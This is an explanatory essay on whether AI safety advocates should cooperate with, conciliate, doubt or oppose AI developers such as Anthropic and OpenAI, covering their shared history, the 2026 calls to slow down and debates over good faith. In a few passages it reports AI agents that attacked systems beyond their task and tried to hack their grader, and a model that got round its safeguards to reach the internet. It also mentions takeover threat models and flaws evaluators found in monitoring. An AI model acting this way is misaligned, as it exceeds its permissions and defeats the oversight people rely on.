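# How AI safety advocates should position themselves toward AI developers: cooperation, conciliation or scepticism

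## Who AI safety advocates and AI developers are, and how they are connected

AI safety advocates are people who work to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence (AI). AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and journalists and insiders usually call them "labs". Some advocates work for developers, others test developers' models under agreements with them, and others want developers to stop their main work. Advocates also helped to found and fund several of the developers, so the dispute over how to treat these companies has largely been among people who know one another.

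### What advocates fear and what developers do

Severe risk means harm to a whole society or to humanity. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei listed as risks the loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Many advocates have something worse in mind, which they call existential catastrophe. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found that most shared the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of the term as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, with or without extinction.

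Seven of the 17 experts accepted, to some degree, a takeover story in which someone builds a highly capable system whose goals do not quite match its operator's, and which may behave well only while people can still correct it. Two rejected that story outright. Some worried more about extreme inequality or a slow loss of human influence. Four included recklessness or carelessness by companies in their accounts of how extinction might happen, which is one reason advocates care so much about the conduct of a handful of firms. The sample was small, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old and influential safety organisation with a bleak outlook, was available to talk.

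A developer builds a model in stages. The first is pretraining, which *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) describes as the longest and most expensive stage, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a body of data. Much of the training that follows is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program, the grader, rewards the better attempts. Staff then test the model, use it inside the company and usually release it.

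The internal use matters more than it used to. Amodei wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because models now help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, in what UA.News calls the largest initial public offering in history. Anthropic also publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models grow more capable. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, when a model reaches a specified threshold of capability or risk, Anthropic must add the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026.

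### The kinds of advocate

The AI safety advocates who work most closely with the models are employed by the developers. In 2022, two of the largest AI safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI. These teams are not firmly separated from the rest of a company. According to UA.News, by November 2026 Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to compliance, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

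Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety claims. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), says that these evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its public release. A dangerous model could do harm inside the company long before then, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Evaluators have therefore asked to be involved earlier.

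In November 2026 OpenAI signed AI safety agreements with four firms, whose tasks ITPro describes in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR is to examine alignment (whether a model's actions match what people intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is to analyse models during training. Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months and find out whether models covertly work against their developers, as it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

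Research nonprofits and policy groups are less closely tied to developers. The AI Futures Project writes forecasts and plans for slowing AI down, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, founded in Oxford, studies what governments and companies might do. Campaigners address the public and politicians. Their best-known document is a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calling for a six-month halt to AI development. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, backed it. Some of the funders who pay for much of this work have also put money into developers.

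### A shared history

Three of the leading developers had founders who feared the technology they planned to build. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His co-founder Demis Hassabis has said he imagined pausing development as such systems came near so that the world's best minds could study them. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as quoted in TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to set up what they presented as a more careful company. Amodei, one of those founders, dates his work on AI risk to 2016 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

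Funding also connects the two groups. Anthropic said an early $580 million funding round was for AI safety and research, and according to one account from the time, most of the money came from rationalists and effective altruists. Rationalists are a loose community, much of it online, with a long interest in reasoning and AI risk. Effective altruists try to work out where money and careers do the most good. Much of the staff at AI safety nonprofits also comes from these two communities. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, has listed openings at OpenAI and Anthropic on its job board.

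People move between AI developers. Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI, then as a researcher at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026 in protest at what he saw as competition put before safety, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg and now runs Microsoft's AI division. Developers' employees and critics also post on the same discussion sites, including LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. McLean conducted his interviews partly because so much of what people in the field believed had never been written down and was shared in "lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces".

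### The fossil fuel comparison

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a "fossil fuel community" to show how odd this arrangement would look in another industry. Exxon and Shell would do "fossil fuel capabilities", while Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would do "fossil fuel safety". They would all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might one day get bored of protest and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety already worked like this. His readers kept asking him why people who thought AI might end the world did not treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies.

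Alexander's answer was fear of a race. If advocates set out to shame the companies, they would most affect those whose staff cared what advocates thought, which at the time meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If these slowed down, the lead would pass to the firms just behind them, such as Facebook (now Meta), which cared less. Alexander asked whether people would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044, using dates he admitted he had made up. Government regulation could hold back both, but American rules do not bind China, so the choice would then include China in 2048. On this view, unlike in the oil business, what matters is who gets there first, and a campaign against careful companies makes it more likely that a careless one will.

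He also thought that friendly relations with developers benefited AI safety, and that the case for turning on them was "pretty slim". Developers funded good safety teams and gave them the newest models. Ordinary AI researchers, whom the field needed as recruits, were neutral or friendly towards safety, but might not stay so if advocates became openly hostile to their profession. Companies were also listening to one team he knew of that was proposing a common policy on publishing dangerous results.

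Nobody had the numbers needed to judge how much of this holds. Alexander conceded that if the choice were between AI arriving in 2030 and in 2060, thirty extra years of alignment research might be worth a less careful winner. His own account of the history also fits poorly with his conclusion. He thought that OpenAI's creation had probably started a race with DeepMind, so companies that advocates had helped to create were partly responsible for the danger that made advocates reluctant to fight AI companies. Some of McLean's interviewees later counted support for the leading companies, and the race that followed, among the movement's mistakes. Others thought the mistake was calling for a pause, and McLean found no consensus.

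### The autumn of 2026

For years, advocates publicly called for AI to slow down, and AI companies made no such call, regardless of what their founders had once written. The arrangement between the two sides depended on this difference.

That changed after a run of incidents with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the grader that scored them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But there had been similar, milder incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet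 with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, days after Coxon's resignation. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Coxon had accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives". Amodei asked companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models' abilities, so that safety work could keep up, but he explicitly did not call for a halt. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company should give a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's, similar to that of the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though some would need their governments'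 help to do so. The third and hardest step is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to act as agents or seriously deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study during it. He now thought an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

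According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the heads of the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They did not all mean the same thing. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same kind of access. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Boston 25 News), he added that progress would still be rapid, only slower than it could be. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but expected research to go on as before and thought companies might instead hold new abilities back from the public. Hassabis called the direction correct and said the details needed work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed deliberate pacing as long as a handful of companies did not control it.

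Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused, saying that each company already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely and could do so on its own. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia saw no need for new laws. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic.

Alexander's 2022 sorting of the companies has held up fairly well in one respect, since the three he thought would listen to safety advocates now use much of the advocates' language and Meta does not. But the most serious of the incidents took place at OpenAI, one of the companies whose lead he had thought worth protecting, and this counts against his sorting.

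Some action followed these statements. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, in Business Standard, reports both steps and an essay published the same day, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far a superintelligent system may exceed human abilities. Earlier in November, California had sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the company's culture put growth and speed ahead of safety.

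Advocates and developers still want different things. Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcoming Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but disagreeing with it about a pause. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland wants one as soon as possible, followed by hard negotiation with China, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead.

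Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should regulate itself and observed that the man proposing to slow the race was then winning it. In 2022, safety advocates could identify likely allies by whether they took the danger of AI seriously. That is harder now because the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly say they do, while their companies continue to build AI. Advocates have to decide whether to work with these companies, go easy on them so that they keep listening, believe only what outsiders can check, or try to stop them.

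## Cooperation, conciliation, scepticism and opposition defined

Scepticism is a belief about AI developers, while cooperation, conciliation and opposition are ways of acting towards them, so the four don't form a single scale from friendly to hostile. An advocate who doubts everything a company publishes can work with it, try to placate it or campaign against it.

Cooperation is joint work with a developer on agreed terms. A safety researcher who takes a job at Google DeepMind cooperates with it, and so does an evaluator that tests the company's models by agreement. The terms may include a right to publish unfavourable findings, so cooperation does not by itself require trust or silence.

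Conciliation is softening or withholding criticism, or extending charity, to keep a developer open, friendly or willing to listen. The motive is part of the definition, so someone who has no criticism to make, or who defends a company because they think it is right, is not conciliating. The AI researcher Andrew Critch asked other advocates not to vilify OpenAI. Whether this was conciliation depends on his reasons, which outsiders can rarely be sure of. Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, gives a clear example from his own past in *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), written after he left OpenAI. He came across an old post about criticism of AI companies and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he feared the AI safety community would alienate OpenAI, and he now finds this horrifying.

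Institutional scepticism means relying on a developer's statements only as far as someone can check or enforce them, however sincere its staff may be. A sceptic does not assume, as a cynic would, that the statements are false. In the summer of 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026), OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. They took a sceptical position by reporting this claim and saying that they had not verified the fixes.

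Opposition means trying to stop or constrain a developer's main work against its will. That work is training and selling ever more capable models, so asking a company to fix one fault is not opposition. Developers want different things, so the same campaign can oppose one and help another. For example, a campaigner who lobbies for the limits on progress that Amodei proposed and Zuckerberg rejected opposes Meta and helps Anthropic.

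The most familiar combination is cooperation with scepticism, as when an auditor works in a bank's offices with the bank's consent and still checks its accounts. A lobbyist who privately disbelieves a company may praise it in public to keep a meeting, which combines scepticism with conciliation. A nonprofit can combine cooperation with opposition by testing a developer's models while campaigning for a law the developer opposes. *did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a discussion of Ngo's recent writing, lists "trusting Anthropic too much" among the field's mistakes, separately from doing safety research that mostly makes models more capable. Someone could correct either the error of belief or the error of conduct without correcting the other.

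### Leaders, companies and rules

An advocate who says they trust Anthropic may mean that Amodei believes what he writes, that the company will keep its promises even when doing so is expensive, or that laws and contracts leave it little choice but to keep them. These are separate judgments about a leader's sincerity, a company's reliability and the rules that bind it, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

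Altman's promise about access shows how a promise can be sincere without being reliable. In September 2026 he promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's agreements with four of them followed in November. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

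None of this settles whether Altman meant what he said in September. He may have meant it and then run into objections from his own lawyers or security staff. Anyone who had planned around the promise would be let down either way, so in practice reliability matters more than sincerity. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the arrangement because it was voluntary and the evaluators were good, but insisted that it did not meet Altman's commitment.

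Sincerity is also hard to judge in person. Ngo recalls Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that it would be safer to improve AI algorithms quickly, because otherwise unused computing power would accumulate and a later breakthrough could suddenly make AI far more capable. Ngo believed him until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the computing power. He concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. He thinks he was slow to see it partly because Altman has an "earnestness field", meaning that his voice and manner strongly suggest sincerity. This is one former employee's account, and people do change their plans, but it is a reason to doubt advocates who vouch for a leader because they have met him.

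Rules can bind a company even when its leaders are insincere, if somebody enforces them. According to ITPro, OpenAI said its new assessments would support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so trusting it means trusting the companies that signed it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't require that trust, because a court can order a company to change what it does. The state's attorney general alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and OpenAI will have to answer this allegation whatever its leaders' intentions.

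Some people in AI safety think it is a mistake to talk about trusting a company at all, because its executives, employees, board members, investors and contractors influence different decisions, and one should ask about each of them. The usual reply is that a company also makes decisions and promises as a body, so one can ask whether it keeps its promises. Both points seem right. A group of honest people can produce an unreliable company, for example when the person who made a promise leaves or the board overrules them. Distrusting a company therefore need not mean accusing anyone who works there.

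An honest developer may also have poor judgement. An AI safety researcher who raised this objection about Anthropic worried mainly that its leaders were much less concerned than he was about AI systems turning against people. If so, they might be entirely honest and still respond to ambiguous warning signs by building a more powerful model.

### Tone and place

Tone is a poor guide to stance. Martin Luther King used the language of brotherhood in his most famous speech while demanding an end to segregation. A campaigner can politely ask a government to shut a developer down, and an evaluator can be rude to a company's engineers while helping them release a safer model. Speakers also do not fully control how others hear their tone. Employees told that their company is reckless will probably take it as hostile, however gently someone says it.

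Inferring a stance from where someone works is just as risky. An employee may doubt what management says, and someone at an outside policy group may soften their criticism of a company because the group needs invitations and data. The distinction between insiders and outsiders has also become less clear. The METR and Redwood researchers who examined OpenAI's monitoring worked under escort on its premises, using OpenAI devices that never left the building, while remaining on the staff of other organisations.

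### Tegmark's two camps

Advocates also disagree about whether anyone should be building superintelligence now, which is easy to mistake for a disagreement about how to treat companies. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), by Max Tegmark, a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, divides the field into two camps on this question. People in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely", typically because they think capitalism, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country had better build it first. People in Camp B do not want to race, typically because they expect superintelligence to be uncontrollable or to end in tyranny, disempowerment or extinction.

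Tegmark used two public statements to tell the camps apart. Members of both camps, including Amodei, Hassabis and Altman, signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. The 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it. Tegmark offered it to the chief executives of all the leading American developers, and none signed. He did not think that a person's employer determined their camp, however, and mentioned someone at a top company who would have signed but feared the professional consequences. In his view, Camp A tends to support self-regulation and voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to support binding standards like those for medicines, which a company may not sell until independent experts have approved them.

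Many readers objected. Raemon, a regular writer on LessWrong, thought the distinction was roughly real but worried that asking people to pick a side would harden two loose groups. Raemon also pointed out that the division puts two different views in one camp: "never build superintelligence" and "don't build it until it can be done safely". Others answered that both views currently call for an end to racing, and that their supporters could argue about the rest after a moratorium. Another reader defended the sharp division, arguing that people who wanted to prevent superintelligence and people who wanted to build it had been passing as allies for too long.

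A commenter proposed a Group C for people who want both alignment work and efforts to stop the race to have enough resources, because they are very uncertain whether superintelligence can be aligned under race conditions or whether the race can be stopped. Someone else called Group C "fake", arguing that nearly everyone who claims to belong to it actually supports racing. A third reader replied that a group with many insincere members still has sincere ones. At least one person in the discussion fitted the description. They worked on alignment because they expected attempts to stop the race to fail, but they joined those attempts too. Nobody estimated the group's size, but its position makes sense and Tegmark's scheme doesn't include it.

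Some members of Camp A had a more political complaint. One wrote that Camp B was asking for a treaty much broader than any that exists, at a time when Russia was at war in Europe and China was threatening an American ally. The same writer added that Camp B had hardly begun to work out how governments would agree to the treaty or enforce it. This argument is about feasibility and has little to do with whether developers deserve trust.

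People in either camp can take any of the four stances. A Camp A researcher may believe the United States has to win the race and want the government to take tight control of OpenAI to win it, which OpenAI would resist. A Camp B researcher may test Anthropic's models because frightening results could help persuade governments to stop everyone. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander presented a scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI. Supporters of this idea want the race to end but still have to decide how to treat Anthropic and OpenAI until it does.

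### Plan 1 and Plan 2

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025), which a self-described alignment pessimist posted in response to Tegmark the same month, replaced the camps with two courses of action. Plan 1 is to get international agreement to stop the race, put humanity on a better path and build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go as well as possible even if the race cannot be stopped. People choose the plan they think is more likely to succeed, but the two are compatible, so someone working on Plan 2 can sign a statement in favour of Plan 1 without losing anything.

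The post argued that even people who place more hope in Plan 2 should often put their next dollar into Plan 1. By the writer's estimate, Plan 2 already received much more money, so an extra contribution to Plan 1 would achieve more. This argument is sound if the estimate is right and the two plans do not interfere with each other, but the post gave no funding figures.

A reply challenged the assumption that the plans do not interfere with each other. If many safety experts work only on Plan 2, the public may conclude that the risk is manageable. Companies that want to race can point to these experts and ask why they aren't calling for a halt if things are really so dangerous. Cooperation with developers generally raises the same problem, because outsiders may be reassured when a researcher joins a company, even if the researcher trusts nothing it says.

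The writer also divided Plan 2's supporters into Type 2 people, who sincerely want to help, and Type 3 people, who want status and have persuaded themselves that they must reach superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. The two types mix socially, so Type 2 people pick up Type 3 people's reluctance to support Plan 1. The writer objected to Tegmark's question mainly because it would push the two types closer together. Raemon suggested several possible biases, including a desire for money, a wish not to look weird in front of friends and a need to feel some control over events.

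Type 3 people are hard to recognise. The post's test is whether they find some reason to refuse when asked to support Plan 1. But an OpenAI employee who commented on Tegmark's post refused to sign the 2025 statement and gave reasons that deserve an answer. He wrote that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that a ban would probably drive development into secrecy, which he considered terrible for safety. An outsider cannot easily tell whether such reasons are sincere, so a refusal alone proves little about anyone's motives.

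### What Ngo meant by "cooperative"

Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) is about how advocates deal with society at large, although its title sounds like a call to cooperate with AI companies. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote it, made three claims on the subject.

His first claim was that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. Advocates raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, try to shape the values of AI systems, prefer to give jobs and grants to people who share their concerns, and recruit students. Every movement does some of this, but Ngo thought AI safety did more than most because its members care so much about results, feel the matter is urgent, expect the rest of the world to act too late, and concentrate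 on elites.

Ngo next claimed that the world defends itself against people who gather power. Because good arguments are often excuses made up afterwards, he said, outsiders ignore the stated reasons and look at who would end up stronger. His examples included criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial press coverage and a movement for faster AI development and openly available models.

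The third claim was that strategies of this kind would become more of a gamble. Early believers in AI could gain a lot of power as it became more important, but control of AI would also attract people who are extremely good at winning power struggles. Ngo recommended work that the public would see as legitimate, such as informing people and preventing concentrations of power. He also thought it would matter less whether decision-makers already worried about AI, and more whether they were competent. Later he added that advocates should stop seeing it as their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because that view leads them to try to control other people, who then push back.

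An advocate could follow all of this advice and be either gentle or harsh with OpenAI, but the first replies were about OpenAI. Readers pointed out, without accusing Ngo of writing propaganda, that he had not mentioned working there, although the company was trying to build what it called the most powerful technology humanity had yet invented. One compared him to a tobacco company employee, who might have useful advice for people worried about smoking but ought to say where he works. Ngo added a disclosure and a note that AI companies are strongly power-seeking too, which he had left out because people had mostly "priced in" the idea. A critic replied that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues from acquiring far more power than any company ever had.

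Another reader warned that there is a fine line between being cooperative and advocating only the policies that big companies are comfortable with. That line separates cooperation from conciliation, and readers were bound to ask which side an essay from inside OpenAI was on.

Ngo's account has other weak points. When a reader asked whether he was sure that groups such as the Sierra Club sought less power, he said he was not, and neither had a measurement. Readers also disputed whether advocates' behaviour had caused the backlash, arguing that enthusiasts for rapid progress would have disliked any proposal to slow it. A later reviewer on LessWrong gave the post a score of 0 and thought that AI safety would become polarised in the United States once it was a prominent political issue, however its advocates behaved.

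By 2026 Ngo was blaming the field for its "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people", and said he was more excited by the movement to pause AI than by the rest of the alignment community. He still distrusted advocates who seek power for good causes. So he still wanted restraint towards society, now combined with open criticism of the companies.

### Three hard cases

An evaluator that is paid by a developer and then publishes a damaging report about it is combining cooperation with scepticism. This would become opposition only if the evaluator were trying to stop the company's main work, which a damaging report need not aim to do. OpenAI said that findings from METR and Redwood had helped to strengthen its safeguards. But the two organisations had agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information. If they accepted these limits to get access,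 they were cooperating. An evaluator that softens its summary in the hope of being invited back is engaging in conciliation, but readers who see only the summary cannot tell the difference. Payment increases the temptation to do this, but accepting it is not itself conciliation.

An employee who signs a critical letter and goes on training models is harder to classify. If the letter asks for better security, the employee is both cooperating and criticising, which is common. If it asks for a ban on superintelligence, the employee is helping with the company's main work while also trying to stop it, though the training probably has more effect than the signature. The definitions allow this because they apply to actions, and people sometimes act inconsistently. The employee may also have a consistent view, since they may think that every company should stop this work but that resigning would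 not make any of them stop.

How much a signature shows about an employee's beliefs depends on what they risk by signing. The OpenAI employee who declined to sign Tegmark's statement encouraged colleagues who agreed with it to sign, and expected that this wouldn't harm their careers. As far as he knew, nobody at OpenAI had suffered for signing a petition in favour of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. Another commenter suspected that people were also afraid of how the company might behave in future. Tegmark's way round this was to let employees promise to sign once a certain number of their colleagues had done the same.

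The last case is a campaigner who thinks the heads of the AI companies are sincere but wants to ban what they are doing. These views are consistent, because sincere people can be wrong about whether a machine is safe. One of the people who replied to Tegmark held nearly this position. He did not think people in Camp A were immoral merely for being in it, but he thought they had to be told to stop because otherwise everyone would die, and he was willing to shame people if necessary. Such a campaigner would have no reason to call anyone a liar, but he would still want inspectors, because the companies might disobey a ban once it began to cost them money.

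## The argument for trusting developers' good faith

Good faith means sincerely meaning what one says about risk and safety. Many advocates think the leading AI developers have it, and that advocates should therefore treat them as partners. They seldom write the argument out in full, but it needs four claims:

1. The leaders of these companies, and many of their staff, sincerely believe that AI could be catastrophic.
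2. Sincere people act on such a belief when they can.
3. These people control enough of their companies to do so.
4. Advocates therefore achieve more by treating them as partners than as adversaries.

Most of the public debate has been about whether developers are sincere, because many people think their warnings about AI are a sales technique. Some say companies call AI dangerous to make it sound powerful. Others suspect them of distracting the public from harms AI already causes, or of seeking regulation that only a few large companies could satisfy. In October 2026 Scott Alexander, who had drawn the fossil fuel comparison four years earlier, argued that all these explanations were plainly false.

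### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander's best evidence is historical. In October 2013, before he worked in technology, Amodei discussed AI risk strategy at length with a group that included Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence. By 2017 he was working on safety at OpenAI and had told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between companies. Musk compared AI to summoning a demon in 2014, and later promised $10 million for safety work. Altman published his warning in February 2015 and asked governments to regulate the technology.

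These men cannot have invented the fear to promote products that did not yet exist. Altman is the weakest example of the three, since he founded OpenAI only ten months later and may already have had something like it in mind. But if talk of extinction were simply good marketing, one would expect more of the industry to use it. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia play the danger down, although their companies would also profit if people thought AI was immensely powerful.

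Old statements do not prove that anyone still believes them, but Amodei's estimates, at least, have not shrunk much as his company has grown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, he said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

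When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt". In his post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. He is only one witness, but companies that were exaggerating the danger to sell products would express more fear to the press than in private.

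### What other researchers think

Alexander also argued that experts with no stake in the big companies are just as worried. He relied on a survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that since 2016 has polled researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the latest results. Alexander reported that over half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

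Both figures are right, but AI Impacts collected the survey answers in December 2024 and did not publish them until September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey went to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18%. Across three pooled versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

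Answers varied widely around the median. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that the middle 90% of answers in the 2023 round ran from 0% to 70%. Worried researchers also disagreed on what to do. When asked in 2024 which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

The survey's critics say its questions push people towards alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replied to a related worry, that frightened people are more likely to respond. The invitation did not mention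 risk, and respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same median, 5%, as everyone else. That is a good answer to the worry about who responds, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's complaint, since a leading question might most affect people who had never thought about the subject. These checks also come from 2023, when 15% of those invited took part.

A team at University College London got a very different result by asking an open question. It surveyed more than 4,000 researchers (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*), and Portfolio reports that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation. AI Impacts reports that only 4% of the people invited to the London survey answered it.

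So the concern is common among researchers who do not run AI companies. The survey does not establish Alexander's stronger claim that insiders are no more worried than outsiders. AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled.

### The people who left

Employees who resign lose most of their reason to promote the company, yet several prominent former employees still fear AI. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% (Irving 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic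 researcher's human extinction warning*). Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at around 80%, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares.

Alexander counts Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, among the experts unconnected to a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so he belongs with the people who left such companies. His example still supports Alexander's argument, because he quit to warn people.

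Former employees disagree, however. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning evidence could prove them wrong. She did not think the extinction predictions met that standard. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubted that an AI system could easily make a virus capable of killing everyone.

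The people journalists interview are also a selected group. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, released video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are over-represented. Critics can have interests too. Kokotajlo runs an organisation that depends on people taking the danger seriously, although that interest can hardly explain why he risked the $2 million.

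### What the companies gain by warning

In September 2026 the Associated Press asked experts and analysts what Anthropic and OpenAI stood to gain from warning about AI safety. The Los Angeles Times published the report as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and American midterm elections were close. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, thought they were presenting themselves as the safest investment and using safety to build a "moat" against smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of extinction distracted from existing dangers, such as the military use of AI.

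Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government agency that already tests some companies' models. He criticised the companies for promising to set their own terms for audits and choose their own evaluators instead of asking for more oversight from the agency.

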